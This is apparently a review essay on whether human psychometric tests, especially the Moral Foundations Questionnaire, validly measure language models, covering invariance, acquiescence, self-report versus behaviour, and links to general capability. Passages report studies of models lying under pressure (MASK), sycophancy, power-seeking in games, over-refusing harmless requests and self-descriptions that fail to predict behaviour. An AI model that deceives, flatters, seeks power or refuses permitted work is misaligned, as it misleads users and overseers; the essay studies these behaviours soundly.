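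Psychologists test this in steps. First, the same items must belong to the same factors in both populations (configural invariance). Then the loadings must match, so that one more unit of F moves each answer by the same amount in both populations (metric invariance). This is enough to compare correlations, but comparing averages requires the intercepts to match as well (scalar invariance). The strictest level also requires equal amounts of noise.

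Intercepts are a serious problem for language models. Suppose post-training teaches a model to answer every question about suffering one point higher than a person with the same F would. Over six items, its care score would rise by six points without any extra concern. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, found a gap of about this size between the small open model Gemma 4, which averaged 33.0 on care, and 1,282 Norwegians, who averaged 26.7. Either stronger concern or a shifted intercept could explain the gap, and the averages alone can't distinguish between them.

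A test also needs reliability, meaning that it gives consistent results. One common measure, Cronbach's alpha, rises with the number of items k and their average correlation r:

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

A test that produces consistent answers may still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also check its validity. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate with those of related tests as theory predicts, and ecological validity if its scores match behaviour in realistic situations.

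### Agreeing with opposites

A questionnaire might include the item "People should obey their leaders" and the reversed item "People should feel free to disobey their leaders", both rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). To score the reversed item, the researcher subtracts the answer from 6. A model that answers 4 to both gets a 4 and a 2, which average to 3. Many people also score near the midpoint, so the model looks moderately respectful of authority even though its two answers contradict each other.

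Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, measured this habit with a personality test. They subtracted the average score on reversed items from the average score on normal ones, which gives 2 in the example above. The difference averaged close to zero in about a million people who had taken the test online. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's result was higher than that of 89% of people, but still within the human range. These models are now old.

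The tendency to agree can also create a false factor. Suppose each answer is the sum of the respondent's respect for authority (variance t), tendency to agree (variance a), and noise (variance 1). On reversed items, respect for authority lowers the answer, but the tendency to agree still raises it. Two items worded in the same direction then correlate at (t + a)/(t + a + 1), while an item and its reversed version correlate at (a − t)/(t + a + 1). In the invented populations below, people differ mostly in respect for authority, and models differ mostly in the tendency to agree.

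| Population | Variance of respect for authority (t) | Variance of tendency to agree (a) | Correlation of items worded the same way | Correlation of an item and its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.43 |
| Models | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.43 |

Only the reversed items distinguish the two populations. Six items worded in the same direction would have an alpha of 0.87 in both, and factor analysis would find a single factor with the same loadings. The questionnaire would pass a test of metric invariance even though it measured respect for authority in people and a tendency to agree in models.

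The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has no reverse-scored items. If models differed only in how readily they agree, all five foundation scores would rise and fall together, and a researcher could mistake this for a single factor of general moral concern.

### The human baseline

Failing to find five factors in language models counts against transfer only if the questionnaire reliably yields five factors in people, and it often doesn't. Several studies in Western countries and one in Turkey supported the five-factor structure. But when psychologists gave a 20-item version to students in 27 countries, the standard factor model produced impossible estimates in all nine countries where they first tried it, with at least two of the foundations correlated at more than 1.

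The psychologists then loosened the model by letting some items belong to more than one factor, and it ran in six of the next nine countries. On a fit index where 0.95 counts as good, it scored 0.87 when only the pattern of items had to match across countries. The score fell to 0.82 when the loadings also had to be equal and to 0.62 when the intercepts did too, so the countries' average scores are not comparable. In the last nine countries, the model ran in only two. The short version and the fixed order of the items may have hurt the results, but other questionnaires held up better in the same survey.

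The format of the questions also affects how people's answers group together. In five samples totalling 464,229 people, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023, *Measuring Morality*) found that a bifactor model, which accounts for the two types of question (relevance and agreement) as well as the five foundations, fit much better.

The Norwegian data look more like two groups of concerns than five foundations. Care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and loyalty, authority and sanctity correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, but the correlations between the two groups are only 0.08 to 0.37. Care and fairness have alphas of 0.62 and 0.64, and correcting for this unreliability raises their correlation to about 0.97. The same correction raises the correlation between loyalty and authority to 0.96. The correction is rough, and it is too large if alpha understates reliability, as it often does. Still,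 a language model that treated care and fairness as one concern would not be obviously different from these Norwegians.

### Looking for the same factors in models

Most research on factor structure in models uses personality tests. In a second experiment, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 60-item test of the "Big Five" personality traits and asked each model to answer as 100 different characters. People's answers form five cleanly separate factors, but none of the models' answers did. GPT-4's answers still had an alpha of 0.90 or higher, which would have looked excellent in a study that reported only reliability.

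GPT-4's results were closer to people's under simpler models of the data. When the researchers assumed a single factor behind each trait, GPT-4's answers fit about as well as human ones (0.78 and 0.79 on the same index). When they divided each trait into three narrower ones, the human fit rose to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to 0.55. So GPT-4's answers reflected something about which items belong together, but not the finer structure.

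*Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared three language models with 365 people in Britain, running each model about 400 times instead of having it play different characters. One version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. On a test of "dark" traits such as sadism, the other two models' answers had too little in common to contain any factor. On a test of six ordinary traits, the expected structure gave no usable solution for either model, though it also fit the people's answers poorly.

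Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, used a questionnaire about styles of humour to compare the correlations between factors in six models with those in survey participants. The models' correlations were not much like the participants', whereas those of different subsamples of participants were very similar. The three studies show that a human factor structure can fail to appear in models, but none tested moral foundations.

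Andersen and Dichas gave the moral questionnaire to six open models, asking each question in a separate conversation. This let them calculate average scores but not how a model's answers vary together, so they could not test the five factors. Three of the six models also failed the questionnaire's two attention checks. These models gave flat answers that ignored the content of the questions, so their average scores were meaningless even though they looked nearly human.

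A fourth model, Qwen3-8B, passed the check 99% of the time when 1 was the low end of the scale and 30% of the time when 1 was the high end. It apparently responded more to the digits than to their labels. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed with both scales, but reversing the scale still cut their squared distance from the Norwegian average by about half. Andersen and Dichas could not tell which version was closer to the models' real profiles, so they reported the midpoint between the two.

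### Stable answers and actual behaviour

Larger commercial models give more consistent answers. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese and English, with five runs in each language. The answers were so consistent that a classifier could identify the model from a new run more than 80% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This is good evidence that the answers are reliable, but it isn't evidence that the questionnaires measure the models' character.

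After up to five attempts per item, the models still gave no valid answer to 13% of items, with higher rates for loyalty (27%) and sanctity (22%). Shao and colleagues scored each foundation from the remaining answers, so two models' loyalty scores may come from different questions. Scores on the moral questionnaire also changed more than scores on the other six when the researchers changed the instructions, although the models may have changed too in the two months between the two versions. Shao and colleagues describe the construct validity of such tests in models as provisional. In *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), the same models had different moral profiles in different languages, with relatively high sanctity scores in Hindi.

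In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, the most direct test of validity, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, a test of sexism and a test of racism. When they rephrased the items without changing the meaning, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 Americans. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced consistency far more. After the reversal, one small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism test.

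Scores on the tests correlated with each other roughly as theory predicts. Sexism correlated with racism at 0.47, authority with benevolent sexism (the belief that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and fairness with hostile sexism at −0.37. But all three are weaker than the correlation of about 0.48 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level with only 17 models. A general tendency to agree with statements could also contribute to the two positive correlations, though not to the negative one.

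The researchers then compared the scores with how the models behaved. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people moving to a new city, and gave advice about moral dilemmas. Models that scored lower on sexism and racism tended to show more bias in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with words about warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can count against them in hiring. Scores on the moral foundations had negative or weakly positive correlations with the advice the models gave.

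Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women may trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. This is plausible because a model can learn to reject sexist statements without changing how it writes letters. The exact correlations are uncertain because the comparison covered 16 models and used one task per test. Counting stereotyped words is also a narrow measure of sexism. Even so, the study gives no reason to think that a model's foundation scores predict the advice it gives.

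Models may also answer rephrased items consistently because they are largely insensitive to changes in wording. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, using 30 short moral scenarios and rewordings that changed a few words but altered the meaning. In one scenario, a person who finds an expensive briefcase tries to locate its owner, and in the reworded version, the person tries to locate its key. On a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), people's average rating fell from 3.36 to −0.47 with the rewording, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 3.64 to 3.74.

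The 374 participants each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios. Their average ratings of the two sets correlated at only 0.54, compared with 0.80 to 0.99 for the four models. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. For the two models most affected by the rewording, the correlation between the two sets was not significantly different from the human 0.54 after correction for multiple tests, but in other analyses these models still responded differently from people.

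Some of the scenarios were absurd, including one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. All four models are also old, and stronger models might well account for the briefcase key. The experiment is still a useful warning about reliability, because a model that doesn't respond to small changes in wording will fail when those changes matter, even though it looks reliable when they don't.

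### Who counts as a respondent

Factors describe differences between respondents, so it is unclear how to look for them when a single language model takes a test. Peereboom and colleagues note that a model could be like one average individual or like a whole population, and no one can validate a test on a single individual.

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures abstract values, and asked them to judge 68 concrete moral violations, such as a student copying answers in an exam. They treated each valid run as one participant, with 189 for GPT-4 and 158 for Claude. Each model was reasonably consistent within at least one of the tests. But the researchers called the models hypocritical because their abstract values mostly explained less than 8% of the variation in their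 judgments of the concrete cases, compared with 17 to 38% in people.

A lack of correlation between a model's abstract values and its moral judgments across runs may not be evidence of hypocrisy. If a model always valued fairness highly and always condemned cheating, apart from random variation between runs, its values and judgments would be consistent but uncorrelated, because only the noise would vary. GPT-4's alpha of 0.81 on the questionnaire suggests that its runs did differ systematically, but simply giving higher ratings in some conversations than in others would also produce that result. To show hypocrisy, Nunes and colleagues would need to compare models that differ in their abstract values, or change one model's values and see whether its judgments change too.

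Two measures that rise together across respondents can move in opposite directions within one respondent. Faster typists often make fewer mistakes because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will make more. A factor structure from 400 runs of one model therefore can't confirm or refute a structure that psychologists found by comparing 400 people.

Having a model play different characters produces more varied answers, but these may not reflect the structure of the model's own judgments. If a model plays 100 characters and their answers show the five foundations, the model has learned which moral concerns tend to go together in people. It could learn this from reading about liberals and conservatives. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) separately measures how stable a model's ratings are and how far a character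 moves them. A character can move them a long way. When Andersen and Dichas told their three attentive models to answer as an ordinary Norwegian survey respondent, the models' profiles came 44 to 77% closer to the Norwegian average, although the instruction contained nothing about the survey's results.

Comparing many models is closest to the design of human studies. But models from the same developer share data and training methods, so 17 models provide less information than 17 unrelated people. An apparent moral factor might also just reflect the general capability factor that accounts for most differences on ordinary benchmarks. Jung and colleagues chose not to run a factor analysis because they did not know what a proper sample of models would look like. None of the studies discussed here tests whether the five moral foundations appear as factors across a large set of models.

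### Tests written for language models

Some of these failures may be caused by the questions. An item about pride in one's country makes little sense for a system that has no country, and loyalty was among the topics with the most missing answers in Shao and colleagues' study. Jung and colleagues recommend adapting tests to models, with tasks closer to real use, while still using psychological theory to guide what the tests cover. In a position paper, Sühr and colleagues go further and call for new tests of traits defined for AI systems, which may or may not overlap with human traits.

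Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) adapted the questionnaire format so that respondents could not agree with everything. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, they had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine levels of priority, with a fixed number at each level. The people fell into three groups, named for their main concerns: empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Model families differed considerably in how closely they resembled this human structure.

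Forced ranking prevents a model from agreeing with opposite statements, but it doesn't make repeated answers from one model equivalent to answers from different people. Zheng and colleagues derived the human structure from differences between people, and each model's structure from differences between ten rankings by the same model. When those ten rankings were nearly identical, there was no structure to compare, so they compared the model's average ranking with each human group's typical ranking. This simpler comparison is easier to interpret.

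In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested whether better questions are enough. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models actually do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The responses yielded five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire is very good by the usual internal standards, since the factors were almost the same in both halves of the data and every alpha was at least 0.93.

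Yet the models' descriptions of themselves hardly predicted their behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five traits. The average correlation between the self-descriptions and these ratings was only 0.09. Noise in the ratings can't explain this, because ratings of that quality would allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most consistently, the correlation was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with so few models even that was not clearly above zero.

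Although these were not moral traits and 25 models is a small sample, the result makes it less likely that rewriting the Moral Foundations Questionnaire for language models would be enough, since the items already suited the models and the self-descriptions still failed. A better adaptation would score what models do in realistic situations and use people to check the scoring. In Contreras's study, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at only 0.18 with ratings by people, so a researcher who used only AI judges would have concluded that the responsiveness items worked.

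## Moral test scores and general capability

Language models that are good at one task are usually good at others. A model that solves harder mathematics problems will probably also write better code and know more history. If moral tests follow this pattern, a moral score may be just another measure of general capability, and separate scores for noticing and judging would add little. Researchers can check this by comparing many models' moral scores with their scores on ordinary benchmarks.

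### The general capability factor

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general capability factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and knowledge. All the tests correlated positively with each other, at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. In people, tests of mental ability correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Models can be given much longer tests than people can, which makes their scores less noisy and so raises the correlations, but even the six shortest tests correlated at 0.63.

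One of the 12 tests covered international law, business ethics and philosophy. Its scores correlated at 0.98 with scores on health and 0.99 with scores on a mix of topics that included marketing and computer security. In these models, knowledge of ethics as a subject was therefore hardly distinguishable from knowledge of other subjects.

Later studies found similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category.

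*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) argues that the factor has started to break up. On four benchmarks, the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for 80% among models from the next six months and 64% among later ones, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. However, the last group contains only four models. With random scores for four models on four tests, the first component would still account for about 60% of the variance, so the sample is far too small to show what happened to the factor. Krakauer calls the results provisional, and the first component stayed above 90% when models were added one at a time instead of being split by period.

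### Moral knowledge and moral tendencies

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed a simple way to compare a moral test with general capability. They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary benchmarks, and standardised each benchmark so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then found the first principal component, which gives each benchmark a weight. A model's capability score is its weighted sum:

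capability_i = w_1 z_i1 + w_2 z_i2 + … + w_12 z_i12

where z_ij is the standardised score of model i on benchmark j, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. If the weights were all equal, each would be 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on everything would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56. The component captured 70.8% of the variance.

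Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by moral score, and correlated the two rankings. They scored every moral test so that a higher score is better, and reported correlations as percentages.

| Test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −49.9% |
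| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |

The result for ETHICS is about as high as the 81.5% correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. It is also about what we would expect from an ordinary capability benchmark. If a component captures 70.8% of the variance, the benchmarks that make it up correlate with it at roughly √0.708, or 0.84. A developer could therefore get a higher ETHICS score just by training a larger model, and might present the gain as moral progress.

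More capable models did worse on the other two tests. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of moral knowledge measure capability, while tests of propensities (how a model tends to behave) may measure something else. This resembles evidence that people can know what is right and not do it. Ren and colleagues offered the distinction only as a possibility and warned against relying on it without measuring each new test.

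The warning is sensible, because a tendency that correlates negatively with capability is not independent of it. A correlation of −0.67 lets us predict sycophancy from capability as well as +0.67 would. If ETHICS and sycophancy scores were related only through capability, with which ETHICS correlates at 0.82, they would correlate with each other at about 0.82 × −0.67 = −0.55. The results count against the idea that a single moral quality grows with capability and improves both knowledge and conduct.

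These models are now old, but tests of newer ones also separate knowledge from behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressured to lie. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 87.3% with factual accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents make unsafe choices, found that these choices were only weakly related to general capability. So knowledge improves fairly reliably as models grow, but the effect of scale on behaviour depends on the behaviour tested.

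### Moral judgment and model size

Judging a dilemma requires more than knowing common moral views, but a model's judgment does not show how it would behave. The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models judge dilemmas better.

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave thousands of these scenarios to 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Takemoto measured how strongly nine features, such as age and the number of lives at stake, affected each model's choices, and then calculated the model's distance D from the average human pattern. With S as the number of parameters, the best fit was:

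D ∝ S^−0.10

Larger models were closer to people. The rank correlation between model size and distance from people was −0.73, and the relation held after controlling for model family. A model ten times larger is only about 21% closer, so halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger.

It is less clear that a model is better when its preferences are closer to people's. The nine features in Takemoto's test include social status and physical fitness, so if people favour the fit and the successful, a model that ignored both features would be further from human preferences. Takemoto's test may therefore resemble ETHICS, in that a model can score well on either by predicting what people say.

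*MoReBench* (2025) avoids this by scoring the reasoning and accepting either conclusion. It has 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force yourself to eat an unappetising meal that a friend has cooked. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy listed at least 20 things a good answer should do or avoid, and a language model checks answers against the list. Across 14 models, scores for final answers correlated at between −0.115 and 0.429 with four general benchmarks: a ranking of user preferences and tests of general reasoning, mathematics and programming. Scores for the models' reasoning before they answered correlated at between −0.245 and 0.216 with the same benchmarks. The paper concludes that ordinary benchmarks do not predict moral reasoning.

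Fourteen models are too few to support that conclusion. With that many, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.429 runs from −0.13 to 0.78. The correlations from reasoning traces are even less informative, because some companies release only summaries of the traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.1 for its reasoning and 74.3 for its final answers.

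Answer length is another problem because longer answers can meet more criteria, which may be why the smallest model in several families scored highest. *MoReBench* has a version that divides each score by the length of the answer, but length varied so much more than quality that this version mostly favors short answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest ordinary score for final answers and the highest length-corrected score.

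The criteria are grouped by type, and the scores for each type are more direct evidence about moral components. Across the 14 models, the share of criteria met for identifying moral considerations correlates at 0.99 with the share met for logical reasoning, but at only 0.09 with the share met for avoiding harmful advice. Noticing and reasoning therefore look like one capacity, and caution like a separate tendency, but the same judge gave all the scores, based on the same answers. A longer answer would do better on the first two types, and all the models scored within about five points of each other on the third.

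### A reply about elicitation

Zhu and Lazar argue that *MoReBench* underestimates what models can do, because nobody fits every relevant consideration into one answer. When models wrote the rubrics themselves, as the experts had, small ones did almost as well as leading ones:

| Models | Human considerations captured when writing rubrics | Score for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 83.6–89.0% | 68.2–71.9 |
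| Four small models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4 |

Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. Some combined several demands. When they had other models rewrite these criteria, the scores of 13 models rose by 18.4 points on average, and the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6.

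The reply shows that low scores on *MoReBench* are poor evidence of missing moral knowledge. It is weaker evidence that models reason well, because more general criteria are easier to meet and would raise scores whatever the quality of the answers. A list of common considerations, such as the effects on everyone involved, might also match much of any human rubric. To rule this out, one would need to know how well a rubric for one dilemma captures the considerations in another.

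If Zhu and Lazar are right, a weak correlation between moral test scores and general capability could mean either that moral reasoning is separate from capability or that nearly all models have the relevant knowledge and differ mainly in how they write. The rubric-writing scores support the second explanation, since a model with 8 billion parameters captured more of the human considerations than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

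### Which models are in the sample

*MoReBench* may also have found weak correlations because the 14 models in the original study were all recent reasoning models, which may have been too similar in capability. On ordinary answers, the leading models beat the small ones by about 15 points on average, so scores do rise with capability when the models differ enough.

Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose a moral test correlates with capability at r among all models, and a study samples only models whose capability varies u times as much. The expected correlation in the study is:

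r_study = u r / √(1 − r² + u² r²)

If moral test scores and general capability have a correlation of 0.8 across a set of models, the correlation falls to 0.55 among models that vary half as much in capability and to 0.32 among models that vary a quarter as much. A study of similarly capable models can therefore find a weak correlation even if the moral test mostly measures capability.

Range is only part of the explanation. In another comparison by Zhu and Lazar, two newer small models, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 4B, scored 72.4 and 69.7 under the original rubrics, about the same as GPT-5.4's 70.2. Small models trained with newer methods may have learned to write the kind of answer that scores well under rubrics.

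A very wide range of models has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models separated by years differ on almost any task. In Krakauer's data, the first component of five benchmarks explained 90% of the variance, but 77% once the effect of release date was removed, so some of the general factor is progress over time.

Models also come in related families. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed near-copies until 591 remained. Their results barely changed, but many of the remaining models could still descend from the same few originals. One company's training practices can also look like an ability. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the second component, which was of borderline significance, described models that were good at acting as agents but worse at vision and mathematics, a profile typical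 of Anthropic's Claude models. Similarly, a study with many models from one cautious developer could find a "moral" factor that only reflects that developer's practices.

Saturated tests, on which most models score near the maximum, barely distinguish between models. After Zhu and Lazar's rewriting, all 13 models scored between 84.2 and 91.8. Noise would account for more of the variation in such a narrow range, so the scores would correlate weakly with other measures, including other moral tests.

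### Removing capability from the comparison

Suppose two moral tests, A and B, correlate at 0.7 with each other, and each correlates at 0.8 with a capability score C. The partial correlation estimates how strongly A and B would correlate among models of equal capability:

r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)) = (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17

Capability alone would make the tests correlate at 0.64, which leaves a partial correlation of 0.17, so the apparently strong moral factor nearly disappears. This estimate is sensitive to small differences in how strongly the tests correlate with capability. If each test correlated with capability at 0.7, the partial correlation would be 0.41. The estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only 26 models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.53.

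Noise worsens the problem by lowering the observed correlations, as it does with the tests of Rest's components. The table shows the same example corrected for noise.

| Reliability of A and B | Reliability of C | Corrected correlation of A and B | Corrected correlation of each with C | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.894 | 0.38 |
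| 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.700 | 0.843 | −0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.875 | 0.943 | −0.13 |

In this example, noise in the moral tests makes them look less closely related than they are, while noise in the capability score has the opposite effect because the calculation removes too little of capability's influence. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97, but some of the short ones were near 0.7, so a short moral test could easily need a large correction for noise.

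The capability score should also come from tests other than the ones being analysed. When five tests have nearly equal weights on the first component, what is left of their scores after removing it adds up to roughly zero for each model, so the remainders must correlate at about −0.25 on average, whatever the tests measure. Krakauer removed the component from the same five benchmarks that had produced it, which had nearly equal weights, and took the average remaining correlation of −0.24 as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. The pairs that remained positive, such as advanced mathematics and graduate-level science at 0.59, are better evidence of specialisation than this average.

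*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) found that the first component of a set of alignment tests accounted for 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3 to 20.8% expected by chance. The figure was 28.8% after the part of each score that capability predicted was removed. This is good evidence that alignment tests share something besides capability, although most of the variance lies outside that component. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) also found a general factor across 37 behaviours, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation.

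Two other studies did not find a single factor. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found three factors in 134 models' results on eight benchmarks. One was mostly strictness, with tests that reward refusing harmful requests at one end and a test that rewards answering harmless ones at the other. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models and found no component clearly larger than random data would produce. The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement, since a set with many refusal tests will produce a refusal factor. None of the four studies was designed to compare noticing a moral issue with judging it, so they don't show whether the two would form separate factors among equally capable models.

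### One factor without one mechanism

Even a strong general factor across models would not show that a single mechanism produces each model's moral judgments. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results mostly reflected model size. When Kearns used a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and each test has some measurement error, the dominant factor disappeared and predictions for new benchmarks improved. Size could likewise make scores on different moral tests rise and fall together.

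A general factor can even appear without a common cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916, and Krakauer relates it to language models. Imagine 100 skills that vary independently from one model to another, and tests that each depend equally on 70 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 49 skills and correlate at about 49/70, or 0.70, close to the average of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found. Yet only one or two of the 100 skills would contribute to all 12 tests. Scores for noticing and judging could likewise rise together because both tasks depend on many of the same parts of a model, even if each also depends on parts that the other doesn't need. Correlations across models can't distinguish this from a single moral capacity, but changing one part of a model and testing both abilities might.

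## Gaps between noticing, reasoning and judging in model behaviour

If noticing and judging are separate abilities in language models, some models should reason well about moral facts that they fail to notice on their own. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov and colleagues looked for such gaps. They asked each model to list up to five morally relevant features of a short story, divide 100 points among them by importance, give a reason for each, recommend an action, and name any further information that would help. In each of two experiments, almost 600 people read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

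A Bradley–Terry model turned the choices into a score β for each system. If lay people's answers have a score of 0, the chance that a rater prefers a model's answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

GPT-4o's score of 0.33 for identifying features in the first experiment therefore means that its answer would win about 58 times in 100.

### Moral features in plain sight and in clutter

The first experiment used twelve published vignettes. In one, Heinz's wife will die without a drug that he can't afford, and the druggist refuses to lower the price. It takes little moral sensitivity to see what is at stake. The second experiment used new stories in which the moral issue was harder to spot. In one, which never mentions neglect, Ethan visits a home to check whether it would suit a rescue cat. It has rained recently, a train passes outside, boxes and bags cover the floors, and the family has three thin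 young children in threadbare clothes. Ethan rejects the home and tells his boss what he saw, and she tells him not to tell anyone else.

The table lists the models that differed significantly from lay people.

| Task | Published vignettes | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying features | Better: GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 |
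| Weighting them | Better: GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Worse: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Giving reasons | Better: GPT-4o | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Better: Llama 3.3 | None |
| Naming missing information | Better: DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Better: Gemini 1.5 Flash |

This is roughly what a component model predicts, since the language models did worse at noticing but not at giving reasons or reaching conclusions. They also did worse at weighting, but this adds little evidence because each model weighted its own list. Kilov and colleagues conclude that standard tests may greatly overestimate models' moral reasoning because they supply the relevant facts.

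The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks in the table. For each story, the researchers chose the best of several lay answers but used each model's first answer. They also recruited new lay writers for the second experiment, and its raters lived mostly in Britain instead of North America. Every score is relative to the lay answers, so better lay answers would lower every model's score. Claude's score for identifying features fell by 0.49 between the experiments and DeepSeek's by 0.31. A shift shared by all the models could explain DeepSeek's drop and most of Claude's, but not why Claude's was larger. GPT-4o, which held up fairly well, had rewritten the new stories to remove loaded language, and its own prose may have been easier for it to analyse.

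The second experiment also included professional philosophers, again with the best answer chosen for each story. Raters did not significantly prefer the philosophers to the lay people on any of the five tasks. Perhaps the selected lay answers were already excellent, or perhaps lay raters don't reward what philosophers do better. On average, 73% of raters agreed on the better answer, but with eight or nine raters per pair, random choices would produce about 64% agreement. A test this noisy could easily miss differences in reasoning, so the lack of a gap on reasons and conclusions is weak evidence that the models' reasoning was intact.

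### A larger test with newer models

In their July 2026 test of moral sensitivity, Kilov and colleagues removed human raters from the scoring. GPT-5.4 wrote 4,532 vignettes, and the team kept 1,000 that covered different moral foundations and social settings. To compare the features that a model listed with and without noise, they used an embedding model, which converts each feature into a vector so that features with similar meanings have a high cosine similarity. For two lists A and B, the score is:

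S(A→B) = the average, over the features in A, of each one's highest similarity to any feature in B

The eight main models' scores stayed well above the level for unrelated vignettes, but those of the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B fell to about that level under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect a serious failure. In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise type, noise also changed the number of features the model listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models mostly split the same content into more or fewer features, though they can't rule out that some moral content changed.

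An average can hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of a clean story. In the noisy version, nine have a match at 0.87, but the tenth has disappeared and its nearest match is only 0.60. The average falls from 0.87 to 0.84, which is about the size of the ordinary variation between vignettes, even if the missing feature mattered most. A fairer baseline would compare two sets of answers to the same clean vignette, but the paper does not report one. The team also pooled three answers to each version, so a feature counted as noticed even if it appeared in only one answer.

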